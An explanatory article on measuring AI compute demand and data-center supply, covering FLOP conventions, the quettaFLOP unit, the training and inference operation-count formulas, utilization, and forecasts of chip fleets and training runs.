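# Measuring AI compute demand and data-center supply in FLOPs and quettaFLOPs

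## What a FLOP count measures and how large a quettaFLOP is

AI compute is the arithmetic that computers perform to build and run artificial intelligence models. Analysts usually measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Yearly demand is the number of operations needed to train models and run them for users, and yearly supply is the number that AI chips in data centers can perform. Forecasts of yearly demand for the late 2020s run from under 10^29 operations to over 10^31, so a convenient unit is the quettaFLOP (QFLOP), which is 10^30 operations. Governments, investors and chipmakers want to know whether data centers will keep up with demand, and dividing supply by demand gives a first answer.

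### One operation, and why most of them belong to matrix multiplication

A floating-point number is a computer's form of scientific notation. It has a sign, a few significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point, so the same small number of bits can hold 0.0000012 or 1,200,000. *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* (Azhar, Candelon and colleagues, 2024) defines a FLOP as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of such numbers. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now works on AI at Microsoft, imagines a room full of people with calculators, where each press of the equals key is one FLOP.

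Nearly all of an AI model's operations go into multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in these matrices. To process text, the computer turns it into lists of numbers and multiplies each list by one matrix after another. For each entry of the result, it multiplies each number in a row of the matrix by the matching number in the list, then adds up the products. This takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million parameters, so multiplying one list by it takes about 32 million FLOPs. In general, multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn FLOPs. The other steps, such as rescaling the result or adding two lists, take only a few operations for each of the 4,000 entries, a tiny fraction of the 32 million.

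The factor of two causes some confusion because many researchers count a multiply-add as one operation. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) follows the usual convention of counting it as two, and doubles any figure that other researchers reported in multiply-adds. LeNet-4, an early neural network for reading characters, needed 260,000 multiply-adds to process one image, which is 520,000 FLOPs.

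Every model uses the same few arithmetic operations, so we can add up operations across models and machines. For example, Azhar and colleagues estimate that drafting a short article with a chatbot takes about 5 × 10^15 FLOPs. If 100 million people each did that once a day, in 100 days they would use 5 × 10^25 FLOPs, as many as Google needed to train Gemini Ultra, one of the most compute-intensive models of its time. Chips, dollars or words of output would be harder to add up, because a chip from 2024 does several times the work of one from 2020 and a word from a large model takes more computation than a word from a small one.

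*The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a FLOP is becoming an inconsistent unit as chip designs diverge. Its example is FuriosaAI's RNGD chip, which works on tensor contractions (a generalization of matrix multiplication to tables with more than two dimensions) and does more computation for each piece of data it fetches. But a contraction still consists of multiplications and additions, which can be counted. The design changes how much data has to move per operation, which greatly affects speed and cost but doesn't affect the count. The post's other objection, that the numbers differ in precision, is harder to dismiss.

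### Training, inference and the chips that run them

Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters. The computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error. It repeats this cycle for weeks or months. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to produce output for a user. A developer trains a model once or a few times, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses it.

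Both kinds of work run mainly on AI chips, which are processors with many arithmetic units built for matrix multiplication. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia sells most of those. Chipmakers originally designed GPUs to draw video games, which requires the same multiplications in parallel. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs.

A chip's speed depends on its number format, which sets how many bits it uses for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. Scientific simulations traditionally use 64 bits (FP64), but AI can use much less precise numbers, and NVIDIA's *What Is an Exaflop?* describes the move down to 32, 16 and 8 bits (FP32, FP16 and FP8). The newest chips also offer FP4. BF16 is another 16-bit format, with fewer significant digits than FP16 and a wider range of exponents. A chip can also mix formats. NVIDIA's Volta, for example, multiplied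 matrices in FP16 and summed the products in FP32 to keep the result accurate.

A chip's peak rate is the manufacturer's rating of its highest speed in a given number format. Suleyman lists 312 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) for Nvidia's A100 of 2020, 989 for the H100 of 2022 and 2,250 for the B200 of 2024. These are 16-bit ratings. He also writes that everyone on Earth, doing one calculation per second, would need about 22 days to match one second of a GB300 chip. For eight billion people, that is 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, nearly seven times the B200's figure. Most of the increase comes from a change of format, since the number fits the GB300's 4-bit rating.

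Announcements of large machines have the same problem. TechRadar's *Oracle claims to have the largest AI supercomputer in the cloud* covers a planned system of 800,000 Nvidia GPUs with a peak of 16 zettaFLOP/s (1.6 × 10^22), or 20 petaFLOP/s per GPU. That is about nine times what a B200 does in 16-bit arithmetic. Such figures irritate people who build scientific supercomputers. TechRadar's *How do these 'snort your coffee' numbers arise?* explains that "exascale" has meant to them at least 10^18 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, sustained through a standard benchmark.

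The second half of their complaint concerns the word "sustained." A chip's sustained rate is lower than its peak rate, and utilization is the share of the peak that it turns into useful operations. The TOP500 list of supercomputers reports both a theoretical peak for each machine, which is the sum of what all its components could do at full speed, and the lower rate the machine achieved on the benchmark (AIwire, 2024). AI chips fall short of their peak mostly because they wait for data from their own memory or from other chips. The calculations below assume a round figure of 40% utilization.

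To compare fleets of different chips, forecasters often convert them into H100 equivalents. An H100's peak BF16 performance is close to 10^15 FLOP/s. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a set of AI scenarios, defines H100 equivalents by processing performance. By this measure, a B200 at 2,250 teraFLOP/s counts as about 2.3 H100 equivalents.

### Amounts and rates

The number of operations in a task is an amount, like distance, while the number a machine performs each second is a rate, like speed. The usual abbreviations, FLOPs for the amount and FLOPS for the rate, are easy to confuse because they differ only in the case of the last letter. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* includes a passage in its appendix to distinguish them. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a model of how states compete over AI, uses the system dynamics terms "stock"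 for the amount and "flow" for the rate. Writing the rate as FLOP/s removes the ambiguity, but many authors use other forms for rates. Suleyman calls one teraFLOP "a trillion calculations per second", and AMD's *From CES 2026 to Yottaflops* puts the world's AI capacity in early 2026 at nearly 100 "zettaflops", also a rate.

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) uses "exaFLOPs" for both an amount of computation and a rate in the evidence annex to its plan for national computing infrastructure. The annex opens with the number of new AI models whose training took more than "100,000 exaFLOPs". Here an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations, so the threshold is an amount, 10^5 × 10^18 = 10^23 operations. A few pages later, the department uses the word for a rate, 10^18 operations per second, when it forecasts that private-sector demand will reach 6.1 gigawatts "or 12,000 exaFLOPs"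 by 2030 and that the public sector could need another 420 exaFLOPs.

The second figure, 12,000 exaFLOPs, must be a speed of 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If it were an amount, like the first figure, it would be only about an eighth of the threshold for a single model. One H100 running at its peak could perform that many operations in 139 days, so the work would not require 6.1 gigawatts. At 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, the machines would perform 10^23 operations in just over eight seconds. The public-sector figure confirms this reading, because the department describes it as 20 times the combined capacity of two existing supercomputers, and that kind of capacity is a speed. Over a year, 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s amounts to 3.8 × 10^29 operations, or 0.38 QFLOP. A reader who treated both figures as amounts would be wrong by a factor of about 30 million, the number of seconds in a year.

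### From peta to quetta

Each metric prefix at this end of the scale is a thousand times the one before. The last column of the table shows how long a single H100 would take at 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Unit | Operations | Time on one H100 at its BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|
| petaFLOP | 10^15 | 1 second |
| exaFLOP | 10^18 | 17 minutes |
| zettaFLOP | 10^21 | 12 days |
| yottaFLOP | 10^24 | 32 years |
| ronnaFLOP | 10^27 | 32,000 years |
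| quettaFLOP | 10^30 | 32 million years |

The official list of metric prefixes stopped at yotta until November 2022. That month the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the international body with authority over the metric system, added ronna (symbol R) for 10^27 and quetta (Q) for 10^30.

Although quetta can now be attached to FLOP, no published estimate of AI demand seems to use quettaFLOP or its short form, QFLOP. Most authors write out the power of ten at this scale. Azhar and colleagues put 2028 demand at "~2e30 FLOPs" and supply at "~4e30 FLOPs". McKinsey's *Generative AI* puts 2030 demand at 25 × 10^30. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites an estimate that the world's AI hardware could produce at most 10^22 FLOP/s, and converts it to 3 × 10^29 operations per year.

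*The Evolving Frontier of Future AI Demand*, an investment newsletter article by itsericding, comes closest to using the quettaFLOP by name. It measures world demand in "RonnaFLOPs" and forecasts 12.1 for 2025, 32.9 for 2026 and 65.7 for 2027. AMD also uses a named unit, the yottaflop, but to measure speed.

The forecasts differ widely even in a common unit. itsericding forecasts 0.066 QFLOP for 2027, Azhar and colleagues forecast 2 QFLOP for 2028, and McKinsey forecasts 25 QFLOP for 2030. Growth over three years explains only part of the difference. McKinsey doesn't state the period its total covers. Its analysts built the figure from interactions per user per day and training runs per year, so it is best read as a yearly total, and "QFLOP per year" would have been a clearer unit.

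Older units suited a period when people measured single models. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s, which Clancy and Naugle calculate as 86,400 petaFLOP, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Despite the "per second" in its name, it measures an amount of computation, just as a kilowatt-hour measures an amount of energy. A model at the UK annex's threshold of 10^23 operations takes about 1,160 petaflop/s-days, a number small enough to picture. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* also converts training totals into petaFLOPs to make them "more manageable".

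The older units now produce unwieldy numbers. According to Suleyman, training runs grew from about 10^14 operations for early deep learning models, a tenth of a petaFLOP, to more than 10^26 for the largest models of 2025, which is over 100 billion petaFLOPs or a million petaflop/s-days. World totals are larger still. One QFLOP would cover 10,000 training runs of 10^26 operations each, and equals 11.6 billion petaflop/s-days or a trillion exaFLOPs. Clancy and Naugle, who want to model whole nations, use zettaFLOPs to keep the numbers manageable.

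### One QFLOP per year in chips

A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds. A fleet of chips that performs one QFLOP in a year therefore has to average

10^30 ÷ (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in BF16, so at full speed the job takes

3.2 × 10^22 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 32 million H100s.

No fleet runs at its peak speed. At 40% utilization, the number of H100s needed to perform one QFLOP in a year rises to 80 million. A million H100s at that utilization perform about 0.0125 QFLOP in a year.

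*Compute Forecast* projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100 equivalents. At 40% utilization, the March 2025 stock could perform about 0.13 QFLOP per year, and the projected December 2027 stock could perform about 1.3 QFLOP per year. If the forecast is right, one QFLOP per year is roughly the output of all the world's AI chips at some point in 2027.

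The result depends heavily on the number format. An H100's peak rate in FP8 is twice its BF16 rate, so 16 million of them running at full speed could perform a QFLOP in a year. Clancy and Naugle credit each chip with 4 petaFLOP/s, about four times the BF16 rate, which lowers the count to 8 million H100s. Their figure matches Nvidia's FP8 rating with a further doubling that applies only when half the entries in a matrix are zero.

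### Demand divided by supply

To compare demand with supply, an analyst adds up the operations that all training and inference will require in a given year. Supply for that year is the number of chips times the peak rate of each, times utilization, times the 3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year. The peak rate must be for the number format the models will use. If demand divided by supply is more than one, some of the demand will go unmet.

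Small mismatches between how demand and supply are measured can change whether supply appears sufficient. *Compute Forecast* projects a stock of 100 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2027. At 40% utilization, that stock would supply about 1.26 QFLOP per year in BF16. If demand in 2027 were 1 QFLOP, all in BF16, it would use 79% of that supply. Using the FP8 peak rate by mistake would give 40%, and forgetting utilization would give 32%. The period is easier to get wrong. Chips that arrive in December do almost none of the year's work, and *Compute Forecast* projects that the stock will grow by a factor of 2.25 per year. If growth is steady, the average stock over 2027 is only about 69% of the year-end stock. Supply for the year is then 0.87 QFLOP, and demand is 116% of supply.

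## Counting the operations used to train a model

Training operations are easier to count than inference operations. For an openly documented model, the number of parameters and the amount of training text are enough to estimate the total. Most leading developers keep both figures secret, so outsiders also estimate it from chips, electricity and prices, with much larger errors.

### Six operations per parameter per token

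The standard estimate is

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

A token is the unit of text a language model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word. Active parameters are those a model uses to process a single token. In many recent models they are a small part of the total, because the model contains many blocks of parameters, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. Using the total in the formula would overstate its training compute by a factor of 18.

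The factor of six is the sum of two operations in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the model processes text and predicts each next token, which takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter.

The backward pass starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the layers. At each matrix, the computer calculates how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter, which determines how training adjusts that parameter. It also calculates how the error would respond to a change in the matrix's inputs. Those inputs came from the previous layer, and the computer needs this result to adjust that layer. If the forward step is y = Wx, and g is the gradient of the error with respect to y, the two calculations are gxᵀ and Wᵀg. Each takes two operations per parameter, the same as the forward step, so the backward pass takes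 four.

The 4,000 × 4,000 matrix in the previous section therefore requires 64 million operations per token in the backward pass, on top of the 32 million in the forward pass. Updating the parameters adds a little more computation, but the computer does that only once per batch, and a batch usually holds millions of tokens.

DeepSeek trained its model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs.

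That is about three millionths of a QFLOP.

### What the formula leaves out

Language models also compare each token with the tokens before it, a step called attention. Part of this step multiplies lists from different tokens and involves no parameters, so the formula doesn't count it. In the forward pass, this part adds roughly 2 × layers × passage length × width operations per token, where width is the length of the list that represents a token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from July 2024, has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so the uncounted operations add about 4% to the count on passages of 8,192 tokens and 67% on passages of 131,072 tokens. Developers usually do most of their training on short passages and switch to long ones near the end, so the omission tends to be small for a whole run. It could be larger when a model trains on long records of its own work.

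Recomputation is harder for outsiders to detect. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard some and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the entire forward pass would raise the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. Analysts normally leave the repeated operations out of the count, which lowers measured utilization because the chips spend time on work that isn't counted.

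The formula also covers only the run that produced the model. It leaves out work lost when a machine fails and the developer restarts from the last saved copy, as well as runs that go so badly that the developer abandons them.

### Counting from chip-hours

An analyst who knows how long a developer used its chips can estimate the operations without knowing anything about the model:

training FLOPs ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak rate × utilization.

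The weak point is utilization, which outsiders usually have to guess. Models with published figures for both methods provide a basis for that guess. Their utilization is the number of operations from the formula divided by the number the chips could have done at full speed. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s for the main part of its training. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak BF16 rate but slower links between chips. For Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, lists 16,000 H100s running for 72 days, or 27.6 million chip-hours.

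| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| FLOPs from the formula | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours | 2.66 million | 27.6 million |
| FLOPs at the BF16 peak | 9.5 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^25 |
| Utilization against the BF16 peak | 35% | 39% |

DeepSeek's lower figure is unsurprising given the slower links and a design that sends tokens between chips to reach the right experts. But the company did most of its matrix multiplication in FP8, where the chip's peak rate is twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilization was only about 17%. An analyst who applied the customary 40% to the FP8 peak would get 7.6 × 10^24 operations, 2.3 times the correct number.

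Developers of more recent open models often disclose only part of the data needed for this calculation. For gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, OpenAI disclosed 5.1 billion active parameters and 2.1 million H100-hours but no token count. At 40% utilization, the chips would have performed 3 × 10^24 operations in that time. By the formula, that would be enough to train the model on 98 trillion tokens, more than six times as many as were used for Llama 3.1 405B. More likely, utilization was well below 40%, or much of the time went into a kind of training in which chips do fewer operations per hour.

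### Reinforcement learning

Developers first train a language model to predict existing text, a stage called pre-training. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Because the model generates its own training data during this second stage, the count has to include the operations used to generate it.

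Writing a token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter. Training on that token takes the usual six. If the developer trains once on everything the model writes, the total is eight operations per parameter per token. If the developer trains on only a quarter of the attempts, the total per written token falls to 2 + 6/4 = 3.5 operations per parameter. Some methods also run each attempt through an older copy of the model to stop the new one from drifting too far, which adds another two operations per parameter per token. Using a language model as the grader adds more operations.

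Suppose a model of DeepSeek-V3's size wrote a trillion tokens during reinforcement learning and trained on all of them once. That would take 3 × 10^23 operations, or 9% of the number used in its pre-training. Reinforcement learning's share of chip time would be larger, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory when they generate text. If utilization were 5% for writing and 35% for training (both numbers are illustrative), it would occupy the chips for 22% as long as pre-training did. Converting those chip-hours to operations at a flat 35% would give 2.5 times the actual number.

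Training after the pre-training on ordinary and long passages added little to DeepSeek-V3's total, only about 5,000 chip-hours. Reinforcement learning has since become much more important. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, doesn't reflect it. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article about Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same pre-training loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on an index of general capability and GPT-4o scores 127. The comparison doesn't show how many operations the reinforcement learning took, but it explains why a developer would want to spend more on it and why a count based on pre-training tokens alone is becoming less complete.

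In its proposal for how AI companies could disclose their use of compute, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) puts the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning under internal inference. An analyst who takes training compute from one source and inference compute from another could also easily count those attempts twice or leave them out.

### Most Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations

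On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations (a ten-thousandth of a QFLOP) to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that a clarification on Twitter confirmed that this count includes reinforcement learning.

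The disclosure gives an upper limit but no figures for individual models, and because the limit covers only "most" models, the largest may have used more. Anthropic also has a stake in how these operations are counted. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 operations as a threshold for regulating frontier models, and according to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for the threshold to be 10^25 instead. Still, only Anthropic can count its own operations, so the disclosure is better evidence than any estimate it contradicts.

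Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, reworked his own in a reply to backslashN. He had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 operations. Behind that guess were 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, and the formula gives

6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26.

He now leans towards 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOPs, about a quarter of the earlier estimate. Neither change is large by itself, but he sets the number of tokens in proportion to the number of parameters, so any error in the model's size is squared in the result.

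The size estimate came from Anthropic's price per token and its profit. Those two figures suggest how much chip time each token can use, and utilization then determines how large a model can run in that time. Nesov had assumed 60% to 70% utilization for inference and now guesses about 40%, which implies a smaller model. He also now thinks that the training used BF16, not the FP8 he had assumed, and the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s, not 50,000. His new figures are also guesses, adjusted to fit the disclosure, so their agreement with it isn't evidence that they are right. But they do show how assumptions that each looked sensible can together produce a fourfold error.

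Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic continue pre-training the same model from one release to the next, and that Claude Fable 5.2, for example, is Fable 5.0 with more training. If so, adding their training totals would count the shared training twice. An estimate of yearly demand should instead count the operations the developer performed that year, which may be far fewer than the sum of the totals for the models it released.

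backslashN also worries about the lower counts, because many proposals for international agreements on AI rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. At 40% utilization, 25,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in BF16 in 117 days. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, and he thinks Anthropic's strongest models may have needed more than 10^26 operations.

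### Where the rest of a developer's compute goes

A training run of 10^26 operations is small compared with the number of operations Anthropic can perform in a year. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers.

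To turn dollars into operations we need a price. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic effectively paid about $1.95 per hour in 2024 for the equivalent of one H100. At that price, $8.9 billion buys 4.6 billion hours, or about a million H100 equivalents running for the whole half-year. This is roughly what one would expect, since Epoch AI also puts Anthropic's fleet at more than a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, mainly on the basis of its electric power. (Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit rates, but for chips that are twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, the result is the same.)

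At 40% of the BF16 peak, those hours come to 6.5 × 10^27 operations. If two thirds of the operations went to research and development, that is 4.3 × 10^27, enough for 43 runs of 10^26. Ten models released in those six months, each trained at the 10^26 limit, would account for less than a quarter of the research and development total. But the 40% figure could be wrong, and if research workloads averaged only 20% utilization, the ten runs would make up nearly half. A few models well above 10^26 would also raise the share. Final runs are therefore probably a minority of Anthropic's research compute, but their exact share is uncertain.

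The remainder includes the many small models that researchers train to test an idea or a data set before they risk a large run on it. Larsen and Dean also count the generation and filtering of training data and the use of models inside the company to help with research. They illustrate their proposal with an imaginary company that uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers, while 7% sits idle. These shares are hypothetical and shouldn't be quoted as data.

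Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced a set of metrics that includes how compute is allocated. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives two of the results for the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety work used about 6% of research and development compute, and research that AI carried out used about 12%. Neither figure separates final training runs from experiments.

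This all concerns one company, and others may divide their compute differently. DeepSeek's published chip-hours exclude earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek priced the official training of DeepSeek-V3 at under $6 million, and in early 2025 many people mistook that figure for the cost of developing the model.

Estimating demand by multiplying the number of models by the operations in each final run can miss most of the computation. It is safer to start from all the chips a developer uses for research, if that number is available. Kaplan's correction to the size of final runs doesn't reduce that total, but it means that more of the total went into work other than final runs.

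### The projection of a 2 × 10^29 run by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI projected that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use 10,000 times as many operations as GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The compute in the largest runs had been growing about fourfold per year. To find out what could stop that growth, the researchers estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030.

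| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| Electric power, with training spread across the US | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Latency limits training because each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, and adding chips doesn't shorten that sequence. Power was expected to be the first constraint to limit training.

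The chip-hour method shows how much the projection depends on longer runs and shorter number formats. In BF16 at 40% utilization, finishing 2 × 10^29 operations in 100 days would take 58 million H100s. In FP8 over 300 days, at the same utilization, it would take just under 10 million. Epoch AI expected developers to make both changes. But if the 300-day run reached only 17% of the FP8 peak, as DeepSeek did, it would take about 23 million.

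The 2024 analysis left open whether developers would invest the hundreds of billions of dollars required. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

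Whether single runs have kept up is less clear. Fourfold annual growth from Llama 3.1 405B would put the largest runs at about 10^27 operations by December 2026, more than ten times the ceiling for most of the year's Claude models. But the trend covers only the very largest runs, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed those. It has also postponed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nesov guesses that this run will take 1.5 × 10^27 operations, down from the 6 × 10^27 he previously expected. If he is right, the largest runs are still on trend, and fourfold annual growth would bring them to 2 × 10^29 operations in about mid-2030. The same growth from 10^26 at the end of 2026 wouldn't reach that level until 2032.

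Developers may also stop pursuing such large single runs. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a company could remain at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP because training methods are improving so fast, although it would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP may well be possible in 2030, but that is a weak reason to include one in a demand forecast. Including one would add 0.2 QFLOP, as much as 16 million H100s perform in a year at 40% utilization.

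## Counting the operations used to run a model

Running a model takes a third as many operations per token as training it. The total is hard to estimate because it depends on how many tokens models process and how large those models are. Providers publish some token totals but rarely model sizes.

### Two operations per parameter per token

Inference consists only of forward passes, which take one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token, so

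inference FLOPs ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens.

Inference doesn't need the backward pass because the parameters no longer change. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for writing code, derives the factors of two operations per parameter for inference and six for training. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which estimates the energy that inference uses, mistakenly applies the training factor to the forward pass, so its operation count is three times too high.

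For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the rule gives 2 × 10^11 operations per token. A 500-word answer is about 670 tokens, so generating it takes about 1.3 × 10^14 operations.

### When attention matters

Like the training formula, the rule leaves out attention between tokens. For every earlier token, each layer does about 4 × width operations. According to *UNREAL* (2026), a paper on searching long documents, half of them score how relevant the earlier token is and half add in its content. The next token therefore takes about

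2 × active parameters + 4 × layers × width × tokens of context.

(The training section used 2 instead of 4 because, on average, a token in a passage has only half the passage before it.)

The table shows how much attention adds for two open models. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 32 billion active parameters, 61 layers and 64 attention "heads" per layer. Its column uses the formula in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which uses the number and size of the heads instead of the width.

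| Tokens of context | Added by attention, Llama 3.1 405B | Added by attention, Kimi K2.6 (reading input) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 3% |
| 8,000 | 8% | 25% |
| 32,000 | 33% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 130% | 400% |

Attention matters at shorter contexts for Kimi because the model uses few of its parameters for each token, which shrinks only the first term. Kimi also compresses its stored record of earlier tokens to save memory. Epoch AI calculates that this makes attention take three to four times as many operations when the model is generating text. Attention then nearly doubles the total count at 8,000 tokens of context.

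*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) repeats a rule of thumb from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that attention is a small part of the total as long as the context is less than 12 times the model's width. That limit is too high, because by the formula above, attention in a standard model takes as many operations as everything else when the context is 6 times the width. Attention is a small part only when the context is well below 6 times the width, and narrower models reach that point at shorter contexts. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model from *DiffuMamba* (2025) with a width of 1,920, attention makes up about 83% of the operations at 65,000 tokens.

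Some newer models reduce the number of attention operations by restricting most layers to recent text, or by replacing attention with a running summary of the text. For attention, *UNREAL* counts only the layers that cover the whole context. If that is one layer in four, attention adds about a quarter as many operations as it would if every layer covered the whole context.

### Reading the input and writing the output

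A request has two stages. In prefill, the model reads all the input in parallel and stores intermediate results for each token in a "KV cache". In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and uses the cache to avoid processing the earlier text again. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on interpreting heart recordings with a language model, gives a formula for each stage. Without a small term for choosing the next token, they are

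prefill ≈ 2NT + 4LdT²

decode ≈ 2Nn + 4Ld(nT + n(n − 1)/2)

where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, d the width, T the number of input tokens and n the number of output tokens. The last bracket adds up the growing context: the first output token looks back at T tokens, the second at T + 1, and so on. The T² counts every pair of input tokens. Since a token only looks at earlier ones, efficient software can skip about half of that work.

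Apart from attention, an input token takes the same number of operations as an output token, even though their prices differ. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The output price is higher largely because chips spend much of decode waiting for memory.

Input usually makes up most of a request's tokens. The average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, according to data cited by Epoch AI. Counting only the output would miss about 88% of the tokens.

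Many requests begin with text that the model has already processed, such as standard instructions or the earlier part of a conversation. If the provider has kept the KV cache for that text, it can skip the prefill, which saves two operations per parameter for each cached token. New tokens still have to attend to the cached ones. In one calculation about coding, Epoch AI assumes 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, with 80% of the input cached. That leaves 6,000 of the 26,000 tokens to process, so applying the two-operation rule to all 26,000 would overstate the count by a factor of 4.3.

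Reasoning models write long intermediate notes before they answer, and providers often hide most of these from the user. Hidden tokens take as many operations as visible ones. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) counts them as extra decoding after a single prefill. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101. What a Gigawatt of Data Center Buys*, writes that a reasoning answer can use 10 to 100 times the tokens of an answer without reasoning. For the average OpenRouter request, 10 times the output would double the total to 14,000 tokens, and 100 times the output would raise it to 86,000.

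The number of tokens also depends on the software around the model. OpenAI changed how GPT-5.6 Sol retained reasoning and managed context on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games. The model then used a sixth as many output tokens, and its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

A smaller error comes from speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. The main model also performs operations on the tokens it rejects, which never appear in the output.

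### Images and video

The rule assumes one forward pass per token. Many image and video generators instead start from random noise and refine the whole picture over dozens of passes. For these,

FLOPs ≈ 2 × active parameters × patches × passes,

where patches are the small blocks into which the model divides the picture. Suppose a generator with 10 billion parameters makes an image from 4,096 patches in 30 passes. That takes 2.5 × 10^15 operations plus attention. In *I/O 2026* (2026), Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, puts the number of images that users have made with the company's Nano Banana models at more than 50 billion. If each took that many operations, all of them together would take 1.2 × 10^26, about as many as one large training run.

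Video takes far more operations. A short clip with 100,000 patches and 50 passes would take 10^17 operations on the same model, and attention among that many patches could multiply this several times. These sizes are illustrative. If a provider counted each patch of the finished clip as one token, the text rule would give a total 50 times too low, even without counting attention.

### From users to operations

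To estimate demand from the number of people who use AI, multiply

users × tasks per user per day × tokens per task × operations per token × 365.

For a chatbot with a billion users, the steps might be:

- 1 billion users × 2.5 requests a day = 2.5 billion requests a day
- × 6,800 tokens per request = 1.7 × 10^13 tokens a day
- × 2 × 10^11 operations per token = 3.4 × 10^24 FLOPs a day
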